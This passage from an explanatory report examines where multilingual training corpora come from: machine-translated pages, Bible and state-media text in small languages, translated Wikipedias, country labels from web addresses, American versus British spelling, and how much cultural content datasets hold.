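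Thompson and colleagues started with ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots. Its makers had used software to represent the meaning of each sentence, in any language, as a list of numbers, and had paired sentences with similar numbers. Thompson and colleagues then joined pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if one pair contains "hello" and "hola" and another contains "hello" and "olá", the three words form one group. After removing duplicates, they had 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

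| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Translation quality score | Average length of English sentences | English sentences of conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 characters | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 characters | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 characters | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 characters | 40.1% |

The quality scores come from software that predicts how people would rate a translation. Scores were lower for sentences that appeared in more languages. This held in all eight translation directions tested, such as English to Chinese, and sentence length did not explain it. Thompson and colleagues concluded that most of the sentences with versions in many languages were machine translations. This evidence is indirect, because nobody had labelled the sentences as human or machine translations. But the makers of ParaCrawl,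 one of the parallel datasets that Kreutzer and colleagues audited, also found signs of machine translation. They told the auditors that simple rules for detecting translation plug-ins on websites removed most of ParaCrawl's text in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support.

Sentences that appeared in translation across many languages were more common in smaller languages. In the ten languages with the most data, a sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least.

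Text that appears in many languages also covers a different mix of topics from text that appears in only two. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics. Conversation and opinion was much more common among sentences that appeared in eight or more languages than among those that appeared in two, while business fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, news from 12.2% to 9.5%, and food and drink from 1.7% to 0.9%. Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences that appeared in many languages. Most came from articles that required little expertise or effort, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so the researchers suspect that people wrote the articles in English to earn money from advertising and then used software to translate them.

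The researchers looked up only 100 sentences from one topic, and they acknowledge that other topics may differ. If they are right, smaller languages get a particularly poor sample of English-language culture. A reader of one of these languages would find plenty of advice about happiness but comparatively little news from English-language sources.

### What can this show about a training corpus?

In the table, 57.1% of the sentences are in groups of three or more languages. ccMatrix contains only sentences with at least one apparent translation, so this figure is not an estimate of how much of the web is machine-translated. Of the unique English sentences in the snapshots, 9.4% had an apparent translation, as did 17.5% of the French ones.

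These percentages include originals as well as translations, because Thompson and colleagues did not try to work out which sentence in each group came first. If every group contains exactly one original, about 4.2 billion of the 6.4 billion sentences, or 66%, are translations. Many of the English sentences are probably originals, while most of those in smaller languages are probably translations.

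The evidence is weakest for the smallest languages. Thompson and colleagues knew the total number of sentences for only 54 of the 90 languages, so for the other 36 they could not calculate what share of sentences had a translation. Their conclusion that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages therefore depends on the smaller languages among the 54. They also do not expect the pattern to hold for languages that translation software does not support, which include most of the languages in FineWeb-2.

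Biases in the sample could raise or lower the estimated share of machine-translated text. Many pages link to their own translations, so a crawler that follows links may collect too many translated pages. The software that matched sentences by meaning also scored machine translations slightly higher than human ones, but it missed more translations in low-resource languages. The snapshots end in February 2020, before chatbots made translation even easier, so the share may well be higher now.

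Training corpora also go through filters that ccMatrix did not, and developers measure them in pages or tokens rather than unique sentences. The study is good evidence that translated pages are common in many mid-sized and small languages, but it can't be used to calculate what percentage of mC4 or FineWeb-2 is translated.

Larger languages at least have plenty of other text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* reports that hotel and travel sites are common in its larger parallel datasets but very rare in its single-language ones. Blogging platforms usually supply a significant share of the text in the mid-sized and large single-language datasets. Some blogs contain spam or translations, but many must be by people writing in their own language.

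### Bibles and state media

Many of the smallest languages have no translation software, and most of their online text comes from the Bible. Penedo and colleagues inspected text in more than 500 of FineWeb-2's languages by hand, then marked which of the most common websites across the small languages had Bible or Wikipedia content. They found about 40 Bible sites, including those of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Together, the Bible and Wikipedia sites supply more than half the documents in 70% of FineWeb-2's entries, and the Bible sites account for most of this. The true share of such entries may be higher, because the team marked only the most common sites.

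One reason is that Bible translations are available in many languages. *The eBible Corpus* (2023) describes 1,009 translations of Scripture in 833 languages, all from one website and licensed for reuse. About a quarter are in languages spoken mainly in Papua New Guinea.

Penedo and colleagues think GlotLID's training on Bible text also contributed to the narrow range of sources. GlotLID may fail to recognise the language of a shopkeeper's notice full of slang and English words, because the notice is so unlike Scripture. Some of these languages may therefore have more everyday text online than FineWeb-2 suggests.

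Unlike translated advertising, translated Scripture may have been written with the help of a speaker of the language, and it may be important to its readers. But its content is almost the same in every language. The eBible files each have 41,899 lines, with the same verse on the same line. A model trained on them could learn the grammar of a language in Papua New Guinea but almost nothing about how people there live now.

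In some other small languages, state media supply a substantial share of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, mostly from outlets under state control. The share is only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text. Speakers may well have written all of these pages, but a folder with so much official news still represents a narrow set of viewpoints. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, by contrast, independent public broadcasters supply 6.8% and 6.4% of the pages.

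Developers often do little to correct the mix of sources in small languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model that uses FineWeb-2. For 20 high-resource languages, its developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents. They sampled the other languages at random, which would have left the Bible's share of a small language's text about the same.

### Who writes a small Wikipedia?

Wikipedia is usually the most common source in HPLT's smaller datasets. Many of its small editions depend on translation, even though any speaker of a language can contribute and choose what to write about.

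Volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained some machine translation.

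Wikimedia decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia because its quality was so poor. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed over two decades, according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation software had often produced nonsense. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic only to people who could not read it. Closing the edition does not remove its articles from corpora that already contain them.

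Bad Wikipedia text can also affect how corpus makers treat other pages. When Penedo and colleagues compiled lists of each language's most common words, some Wikipedia editions contained so much English that English words ended up on the lists.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) directly measured the role of bots and translation in 889 Wikipedia articles on selected subjects. The researchers flagged an article if its creator had used Wikipedia's translation tool, if its creator's username suggested a bot, or if most of its recent editors had such usernames. They flagged 13.3% of the articles overall, but 41.5% of those in Swahili (44 of 106). The share was 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European languages.

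These counts cover a different set of articles from the volunteers' estimates. They include every article made with the translation tool, even those a speaker may have carefully corrected, but leave out articles pasted in from Google Translate. When the researchers excluded the flagged articles, their measure of how differently the editions described religion fell only from 0.034 to 0.032. So translation does not explain why the editions resembled each other so closely, at least on the subjects the researchers chose.

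Translation also matters in larger editions. Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, according to an editor interviewed for *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). The editor considers translation, especially from English, an important way to create articles because sources in Korean are relatively scarce. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* (2026) reports that Wikipedia editors restricted several people whom a nonprofit had paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the software had added errors.

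But other Wikipedia editions also contain independent work. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) found that the 36 editions cite more than 5.4 million research publications, about 2.3 million of which do not appear in the English edition. Larger editions tended to have a higher share of publications that no other edition cites. Citations are only one sign of independent work, but they suggest that editions with enough contributors cover a good deal that English Wikipedia does not.

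### Translating English on purpose

Some researchers now translate English text specifically to train models, and there is a good case for doing so. A developer who wants a model to explain chemistry in Welsh or Swahili won't find enough text about chemistry in those languages on the web, and careful translations of good English pages are better than text translated by advertisers.

In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into nine languages, one sentence at a time, with a fairly small translation model. The resulting corpus, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens, including the English originals.

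They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on this text and tested its reasoning and understanding. In Swahili it averaged 44.4%, against 40.2% for Google's Gemma, which is twice its size, and 40.6% for a model built for African languages. In Welsh it scored 38.7%, against 32.3% for Gemma and 37.1% for a larger model built for Britain's languages. Two English-only models, with little or no Welsh training, scored about 31.5% in Welsh, only about 7 points below the best score. Gemma scored higher than their model in French, German, Russian, Spanish and Indonesian.

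In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further by translating 155 million high-quality English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. The resulting corpus may contain more documents than FineWeb-2, but all of them are versions of the same English pages.

One experiment compared models trained on translated text with models of the same design trained on HPLT 2.0, a collection of ordinary web pages in each language. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. In Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the final average score of the HPLT models after about 28 billion tokens, or 72% fewer. By the end of training, their scores were about 15% higher in relative terms (46 instead of 40, for example).

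Idahl and colleagues warn that the gain may have nothing to do with translation. They selected the English pages with a strict quality filter, while the HPLT pages went through a different one. A fair test would apply an equally strict filter to pages originally written in Danish or Dutch. For a small language, though, that might leave too little text to train on, so a developer may still have to choose between good translations and mediocre local pages.

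### Do the tests favour translated text?

Many tests in other languages are translations of English tests. Most of the tests Wang and colleagues used were first written in English, including a set of American grade-school science questions. Translated American pages therefore give a model training text on the kinds of topics that come up in these questions. Idahl and colleagues checked this by comparing the meaning of test questions with that of documents in both corpora. For most tests, more of the closest documents came from the translated corpus. This is a reason not to treat the scores as evidence of local knowledge, though it does not prove that the resemblance caused the gain.

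For a better test of local knowledge, they used Norwegian, which has a set of tests that people created for the language. One asks a model to complete Norwegian idioms, and another uses quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster. On both, the models trained on ordinary Norwegian pages beat those trained on translations throughout training, in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards. The models trained on ordinary pages also did better on average across the whole set. But on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science, the models trained on translations did better later in training.

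The Norwegian result is stronger than it may look, because the translated pages were translated from a better source. The ordinary Norwegian pages probably also contained some machine translation, since HPLT comes from the open web, so a model trained only on Norwegian writers' work might have done even better on idioms and quizzes. However, each model was trained only once, and all of them were small by current standards.

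Multiple-choice tests can also miss awkward language. People had rated the translation systems behind *MultiSynt/MT* very differently, but in Swedish, models trained on the output of three of these systems got almost the same test scores. The differences reappeared when another language model judged how fluently the models wrote. It rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on HPLT, but human readers more often preferred the HPLT models in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the models trained on translations in Bokmål. The human judgements are weak evidence because there were only 482 of them, about half in Swedish.

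Earlier studies that Idahl and colleagues cite are also divided. In Basque and Indian languages, models trained on translated text were competitive on standard tests of understanding. Work on Arabic, Indonesian and Tamil found gaps in language or cultural knowledge, though the translated text was useful for other tasks. These findings are compatible because translation can teach a model facts that are the same in every language, such as how photosynthesis works, but a model can't learn a Norwegian idiom from a translated English page whose author had never heard of it.

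Idahl and colleagues recommend using translations alongside text originally written in the language, which is sensible for Norwegian but much harder for the languages that need extra text most. In Maltese, their translated corpus has 182 times as many tokens as HPLT 3.0. Even if a developer combined the two and repeated the HPLT text ten times, it would make up only about 5% of the Maltese training data. Nobody has yet tested whether that is enough to teach a model what Maltese speakers know, because the comparisons with ordinary web pages did not include the smallest languages.

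## Which countries does the text in each language come from?

Even if speakers of a language had written every page in its folder, we still wouldn't know which countries the pages came from. A Spanish folder could come mostly from Spain or mostly from Mexico. The makers of language datasets rarely record the country. For *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) collected 13,462 records of datasets from research papers and found clear evidence of a country in only 18.2% of them. English appears in 70.7% of the records without any country, compared with 49.9% of those with clear evidence of one, perhaps because researchers tend not to associate English with a particular country. Institutions abroad had also made most of the datasets about 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare.

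Researchers therefore have to infer a text's origin, usually from the names it mentions or its web address.

### Names in the text

The software in *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text, looks each one up in the public database Wikidata, and links it to one or more countries. For a person, it uses the places of birth and death and the country of citizenship, so Albert Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States. The researchers then calculate the share of names linked to countries where many people speak the text's language.

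The results varied widely, even within one collection. In MasakhaNER, a set of texts in African languages from local sources, more than 80% of the names in the Dholuo part had links to Kenya. In the Swahili part, only about 17% had links to the five countries where most Swahili speakers live. Across four English question sets, the share linked to English-speaking countries ranged from 53% to 80%, and was highest for Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. But the United States counts as an English-speaking country, so an English dataset could score 100% without naming anyone in Nigeria.

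Across the same four sets, the size of a country's economy explained 51% to 56% of the variation in how often its people and places were mentioned, compared with 27% to 40% for population.

This method measures which country a text is about, which may not be the country it came from. A Nairobi newspaper's report on an American election would count as mostly American. The method also needs software that can recognise names in each language, and most languages have no good software for this.

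### Web addresses

Web addresses are much easier to process by the billion. In *Mapping Languages*, Dunn (2020) had already sorted 423 billion words from Common Crawl by language and country. FineWeb-CLaR, which Al Ghussin and colleagues released in September 2026, does the same for all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Its region labels mean only that something in a document's address points to a country. The document's author and readers may live elsewhere.

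The researchers first built a table of 1.3 million websites and parts of websites, matching each to a country. They sampled records from Common Crawl snapshots between 2008 and 2026 and counted each record as a weighted vote for a country. A web address with a country ending such as .fr was worth 3 votes if the language settings in the page's code and in the server's reply both agreed with it, and 2 votes if there were no such settings. They added a site or part of a site to the table if one country had at least 3 votes and at least 70% of the total. A high-confidence entry needed at least 20 votes and at least 90% of the total, from at least three snapshots.

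They then looked for evidence in each document's address in a fixed order and used the first country they found:

| Evidence, in order of priority | Example | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Country setting in the address | "country=ca" | 0.05% |
| Table entry for a site's first folder | the /uk folder of an international company | 0.72% |
| Table entry for the full site name | a newspaper's main site | 11.19% |
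| Table entry for the registered domain | all the BBC's .co.uk sites | 3.06% |
| Country code elsewhere in the address | "uk." before a company's name | 1.11% |
| Country ending alone | .de | 9.49% |
| No evidence | most .com addresses | 74.39% |

In all, 25.6% of the documents received a region label. The Arabic pie recipe probably would not, because it has a .com address. If the publisher keeps its Arabic pages in a folder called /ar, the name could mean Arabic or Argentina. If the folder is called /eg, the recipe would be labeled Egyptian, although it is about American families.

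Al Ghussin and colleagues ignore misleading country endings that many foreign sites use, including Tuvalu's .tv and Anguilla's .ai. They don't name Iceland's .is among their exclusions, which may be a gap. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* reports that .is is among the most common country endings in many languages because a large Bible site uses it. Some African Bible translations may therefore be labelled as coming from Iceland, and many African languages have few other country endings in that dataset.

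English documents were the hardest to link to a region. In an earlier version of FineWeb-CLaR, which included all of FineWeb-2 but only a small sample of English, 57% of documents had an identified region. Adding the rest of the English text lowered that share to 25.6%, which implies that only about 19% of the added English documents had one.

The English documents with a region label are also a skewed sample. The largest locale in FineWeb-CLaR is English in Britain, with 1.33 billion documents, more than a quarter of the English documents with a region label. This is probably because British sites often use .co.uk, while American sites mostly use .com and seldom .us. The United States came first in Lucy and colleagues' count from "about" pages. FineWeb-CLaR's labels therefore can't be used to compare the amounts of British and American text.

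Other collections have more clues about which country their text came from. *MAPLE* (2026), which describes models trained with information about where their text came from, reports that 42.7% of its 15.6 million web addresses contain a country code. A list of known publishers identifies the country with more certainty but covers much less text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* matched addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 against a list of state media outlets and found 118 million articles, about 0.4% of the documents in the two corpora.

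### Do the region labels match other evidence?

Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the labels with the server's location and with the region given in the page's code, such as "ar_EG" for Arabic in Egypt. They sampled 1,000 addresses at each confidence level. The percentages cover only the pages with the necessary evidence.

| Comparison | High-confidence labels | Medium | Low | Labels not from the table |
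|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matches the server's country | 21.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% | 37.8% |
| Label matches the declared region | 41.4% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| All three agree | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| All three differ | 14.4% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 33.2% |

The low agreement with server locations is unsurprising because, as with C4, a page's server is often in another country. The disagreement with the declared region is more worrying, because the site's owner may have chosen that region to match the site's readers. Even high-confidence labels match the declared region less than half the time. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because the researchers had used language settings from page code to build their table. Some declared regions may be wrong, though, because website software often fills in American English by default.

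Country endings did much better in a manual check. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) examined 200 popular sites with the endings of eight countries and found that 191 belonged to the country their ending indicated. Small sites may be less reliable, but an ordinary country ending probably identifies the website's country correctly more often than the table above suggests.

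### Sorting the text by topic

Al Ghussin and colleagues also wanted to compare the text from each region with existing tests of models' cultural knowledge. They needed a common set of topics for this, so they used an existing scheme with 14 categories of cultural content, such as knowledge, artifacts, norms and morals, dialects and relationships.

The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each of the 5,954 locales that had at least 500 usable documents. An algorithm grouped each locale's documents into about 135 topics on average. Software then compared each topic with descriptions of the 14 categories and calculated the probability that it belonged to each one. A language model reviewed nearly all the topics and changed the main category for 7.1% of them.

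Many of the category choices are debatable. The topic "Restaurant Dining" in American English went under "concepts", "Sports Media" in Egyptian Arabic under "context", and "Korean Global Education" in Korean under "demographics". When two people sorted 100 topics independently, their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was only 0.25. After discussion, they agreed on a category for 85. The automatic label matched theirs for 19 of these (22.4%), compared with about 7% expected from random guessing among 14 categories.

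The labels are probably worse in smaller languages. The model that compared topics with categories gave almost equal probabilities to all 14 categories for 67% of the topics in languages outside its documented range, compared with 46% in the other languages.

Because the labels were so poor, the researchers tested which results depended on them by repeating the analysis 1,000 times with deliberately scrambled labels. Each topic had a 22.4% chance of keeping its category and otherwise moved to another one at random. They also tried variations, such as moving topics mainly to categories that the software had rated as plausible.

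Every region had some text in every category, and this result held every time. The researchers divided the world into 19 large regions, and each of the 266 combinations of region and category (19 × 14) had at least 50 documents. But 50 is a very low bar for regions with millions of documents. The software also spreads each topic over all 14 categories, so a region with plenty of text will pass almost automatically. The result therefore hardly depends on the labels and holds even when they are scrambled.

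Figures for single locales are less robust. The share of locale and category combinations with fewer than 50 documents and no test was 7.7% when each topic counted partly towards every category, but 37.6% when each topic counted only towards its main category.

### How much text does each region have?

The amount of text from each region is more informative than whether there is any, and it differs between regions by a factor of more than 100. At the locale level, Chichewa in Malawi has only 546 documents. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, found that the amount of web text from a country correlated only 0.49 with its population, so population accounts for about 24% of the variation (0.49² ≈ 0.24). For Twitter text, the correlation was 0.60.

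In 34% of the locales, more than half of the documents come from a single website. In 83 locales, all of the documents do, and the website is typically a multilingual portal or a site that publishes machine-translated articles. A model trained on such a locale's documents would learn about one website rather than a country. These figures depend on the region labels but not on the topic labels.

Most of the text from the Caribbean is in English, so the region appeared to lack text in an early version of the analysis, which used only about a fiftieth of the English documents. Counting all the English documents raised the region's English total from 1.4 million documents to 66.5 million. The region's other main languages have 3.6 million documents, about 5% of its total. In Central Asia, by contrast, about 76% of the text is in the region's own main languages.

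English is an official language in Jamaica, Barbados and several other Caribbean countries, so a search for their culture should include the English folders. But some of the 66.5 million documents counted as Caribbean may come from elsewhere. Antigua's .ag domain is popular with German companies, and Saint Vincent's .vc is popular with venture capital firms. If the method treats these as ordinary country domains, foreign business sites will inflate the Caribbean total.

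Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 277 tests of cultural knowledge, values and similar subjects, and found that 56 of the 266 combinations of region and category had none. Eleven of these gaps were in the Caribbean and ten in Central America. There are 3 million Bosnian documents from Bosnia but no test aimed at that region. A developer could train a model on that text but would have no ready-made test of what the model had learned about Bosnia.

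### Do countries with the same language write about different things?

The researchers next compared the mix of topics in countries that share a language. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical mixes and 1 for two mixes with nothing in common. If P and Q are the two mixes and M is their average, then

distance = √[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)],

where KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ), with one term for each topic.

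Suppose that there are only two topics, food and sport. Country A's text is 60% food and 40% sport, and country B's is half and half. The average is 55% and 45%, so

KL(P, M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0073

KL(Q, M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.0072

and the distance is √0.0073 ≈ 0.085. A shift of 10 percentage points from one topic to the other therefore gives a distance of about 0.085.

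The real distances, over 14 categories, were:

| Language | Countries | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt and Morocco | 0.079 |
| English | India and the United States | 0.071 |
| Chinese | China and Taiwan | 0.047 |

A Spanish pair had a distance of 0.035 and a Portuguese pair 0.028. To measure noise, the researchers split each locale's documents into random halves 50 times and compared the halves each time. The distance was below 0.0019 in 95% of these comparisons. The distance between Egypt and Morocco is about 40 times that figure. In the food and sport example, the distance between Egypt and Morocco would correspond to a shift of about 9 points, and the noise to about a fifth of a point.

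In all five pairs, the difference between the two countries' text stayed well above the noise when the researchers scrambled the labels. But the order of the pairs stayed the same in only 44% to 59% of the runs, even in the more favourable set of simulations. So there is good evidence that Egyptian and Moroccan text differ, but we can't conclude that they differ more than Indian and American text do.

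The size of the distances is also hard to interpret. Since the software spreads every topic over all 14 categories, the mixes look more alike than they should, and the true differences may be larger. But websites can also differ for reasons other than culture. If Moroccan sites in the sample are mostly newspapers and Egyptian ones mostly shops, their topics will differ even if people in the two countries have the same interests. Random halves of one locale contain the same kinds of sites, so the noise level measured from them doesn't include this effect.

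Whatever the cause, more Egyptian pages are a poor substitute for Moroccan ones in an Arabic corpus. Corpus builders can use the region labels to check the balance between countries, at least for pages whose web address indicates a country. The public index, *FineWeb-CLaR-region*, lists 7.92 billion documents with their addresses and labels, and users can retrieve the text from the original corpora.

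### American and British English

Spelling is another way to compare varieties of a language, and it works on .com pages too. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair they calculated

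American share = American uses / (American uses + British uses),

and then combined the shares for each corpus.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% |

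American forms were more common than British ones in all six corpora. The vocabulary figures are less reliable than the spelling figures because the count ignores context. For example, Americans use "lift" as a verb, and each such use counts as British. Spelling has a smaller problem of the same kind, since some British publishers prefer "organize" to "organise".

To check the word list, the researchers measured whether phrases of two to five words were more common in American or British books. This method identified the country of news articles from the BBC and the American site HuffPost 93% of the time. It put the American share of C4 at 73.7%, close to the figure for spelling.

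Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 public datasets for post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. These contained 28.9 million uses of words from the list, of which 76.2% were American. The share ranged from 65.3% in Dolly, a set of instructions and answers written by employees of an American software company, to 89.7% in a version of WizardLM, which a language model generated. Text written by models may make the imbalance worse, though two datasets are too few to establish a pattern. When they asked ten models, including GPT-4o, to answer questions in English, most of each model's answers leaned American. Asking for British English reduced the American share of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions from 79% to 45%.

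Finding the same preference in the data and the answers doesn't prove that one caused the other. The share of spellings that are American also doesn't equal the share of text written by Americans, because people elsewhere use American spelling too.

### What would be a fair share?

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the American share differed from 50%. That is a reasonable way to ask whether a corpus treats two standards equally, but there is no reason to expect English speakers to divide evenly between them. We can calculate several other baselines from the number of speakers:

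| Baseline | American share |
|---|---|
| Equal use of both standards | 50% |
| Native speakers in the United States and Britain only | about 80% |
| All native speakers, if everyone outside the United States used British forms | about 64% |
| All speakers, including second-language speakers, on the same assumption | about 21% |

C4's 75% is below the second baseline and above the other three. The last two baselines are too low because they don't count any Canadians or Filipinos as users of American forms. Canadians mix the two standards, and the about 70 million English speakers in the Philippines mostly follow American usage. Including the Filipino speakers raises the last baseline to about 25%.

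The right baseline depends on what someone claims about the corpus. If C4 is meant to reflect English on the web, we should compare it with the English that people publish there, and 75% may be close to correct. If it is meant to represent the world's English speakers, we have to count India's about 270 million and Nigeria's about 125 million. By that standard, American English is heavily overrepresented.

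If a quarter of C4 follows British spelling conventions, that is about 39 billion tokens, which is ample for teaching a model British spelling. Those tokens come from writers in Britain, India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries, and counting "colour" and "color" can't separate them. A corpus could therefore reach an even balance of American and British spelling by adding only pages from London.

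## Does adding languages to a corpus add cultural content?

A page with an Egyptian web address may be about Egyptian weddings or about how to install a water pump, so finding out whether more languages bring more culture requires judging what the pages are about. For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, had a language model judge the content of 5.6 million items from ten datasets. They report that as they counted more languages within a dataset, the share of cultural items stopped rising, while the number of places in those items kept growing.

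### What counts as cultural

The language model, Cohere's Command A, put each item into one of these categories, or marked it as unclear:

- Knowledge: facts, foods, holidays and customs linked to a place.
- Preference: moral, social or political attitudes, such as a view on the rights of disabled people.
- Dynamics: how people behave in a particular situation, such as which gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt.
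- Bias: stereotypes, such as a story that invites the reader to guess which of two nationalities was drunk.
- General culture: other cultural references, such as a sum in rupees about the cost of an Indian wedding.
- No culture: an equation, for example, or a request for information about Mount Everest.

It also tagged each item's subject area and the place whose culture it concerned. The Arabic recipe for pumpkin pie would probably count as cultural knowledge about the United States.

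To check the tags, Sahu and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages tag a sample of prompts, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two annotators. On the culture tag, the speakers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The language model's agreement with the majority of speakers ranged from 0.11 for Chinese in traditional characters to 0.61 for Hindi. The speakers agreed much more on whether a prompt involved a particular place, with values of at least 0.71 in every language except Korean.

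Some of the disagreement must be about which kind of culture a prompt contains, which doesn't affect the total share of cultural items. The researchers don't report the level of agreement on whether a prompt is cultural at all. They also checked only prompts, so we don't know how well the tags work on web pages. The cultural categories in *FineWeb-CLaR* had a similar problem.

### The share stays level while the places multiply

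For web text, Sahu and colleagues used CulturaX, which combines mC4 and OSCAR. They took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, and ended up with about 860,000 documents in 80 languages. The model tagged 65% of them as cultural.

A level share means that pages in the added languages are about as likely to be cultural as the pages already there, so they still add cultural documents. Of the sample's roughly 559,000 cultural documents, at most 100,000 can be in English, so at least 459,000 are in other languages.

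Whether the share or the amount of cultural text matters depends on how the corpus is used. A researcher looking for text about Ethiopian holidays needs a large enough amount. But a developer can train a model on only a limited amount of text, so adding a language means using less text from the others. If the share of cultural text is the same in every language, the model will be trained on about as much of it as before, spread over more places.

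The growing number of places gives more support to the claim that more languages bring more cultures, but it is a weak test. The count can't fall as documents are added, and a single document is enough to add a place. Each language adds 10,000 documents, and 10,000 more English pages would probably have added some places too. A fairer test would compare a sample in many languages with an equally large sample in English, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Even in that comparison, a German tourist's account of Namibia would add Namibia to the list without adding a Namibian point of view.

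The number of languages is uncertain. A classifier assigned the language labels, and it identified 109 languages in the Aya dataset, but the dataset's makers count 65. Many of the extra labels are probably mistakes on short prompts, so some of the languages at the end of the curve may not be present in the prompt datasets.

### Which places come up in each language?

| Language | Most common places in cultural documents |
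|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil 74.1%, Portugal 10.7%, United States 1.3% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73.4%, Turkey 2.9%, Eritrea 2.4% |
| German | Germany 63.3%, Austria 8.8%, Switzerland 5.8% |
| Spanish | Spain 31.5%, Mexico 13.5%, Argentina 12.5% |
| Arabic | Egypt 18.7%, Saudi Arabia 10.8%, Morocco 5.7% |
| English | United States 18.1%, India 8.3%, United Kingdom 4.5% |

(The percentages are of cultural documents in CulturaX with an identified place.)

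Adding Portuguese to a corpus mostly adds Brazilian content. This is partly justified, since Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, and Portugal still comes up more often than its population would suggest. Angola and Mozambique, where Portuguese is the official language, are underrepresented. Each has more than 30 million people, but neither is among the top five countries, so each has at most 0.74% of the documents, which is France's share.

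Spanish text is skewed towards Europe. Spain comes up more than twice as often as Mexico, although Mexico has well over twice as many people, so Spain comes up about six times as often per person. A developer who adds Spanish to cover Latin America will get a good deal of content about Latin America, but more about Spain than about any other country.

The sampling has little effect on these percentages, because each one describes a single language, but it greatly affects totals across languages. English makes up about 12% of the sample but 36% of the sentences in mC4, one of the two sources of CulturaX. Spanish, the main language of some twenty countries, gets the same 10,000 documents as a language spoken in only one. This probably helps to explain why the 50 most common places in the sample include only one country each from South America, Africa and North America.

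India ranks first, which must be partly because the sample includes 10,000 documents for each of its many languages. But India also ranks first in a large set of prompts that the researchers did not sample equally by language, so the sampling can't be the whole explanation.

### What happens to cultural content after pretraining?

In post-training, developers use separate datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, to prefer some answers to others, and to reason. Sahu and colleagues tagged datasets of each kind, along with real conversations between people and chatbots.

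| Dataset | Content | Items tagged | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | web text for pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | instructions | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | prompts with rated answers | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | reasoning problems | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | users' conversations with chatbots | 2.91 million | 23.9% |
| Aya | instructions written by speakers | 134,000 | 68.0% |

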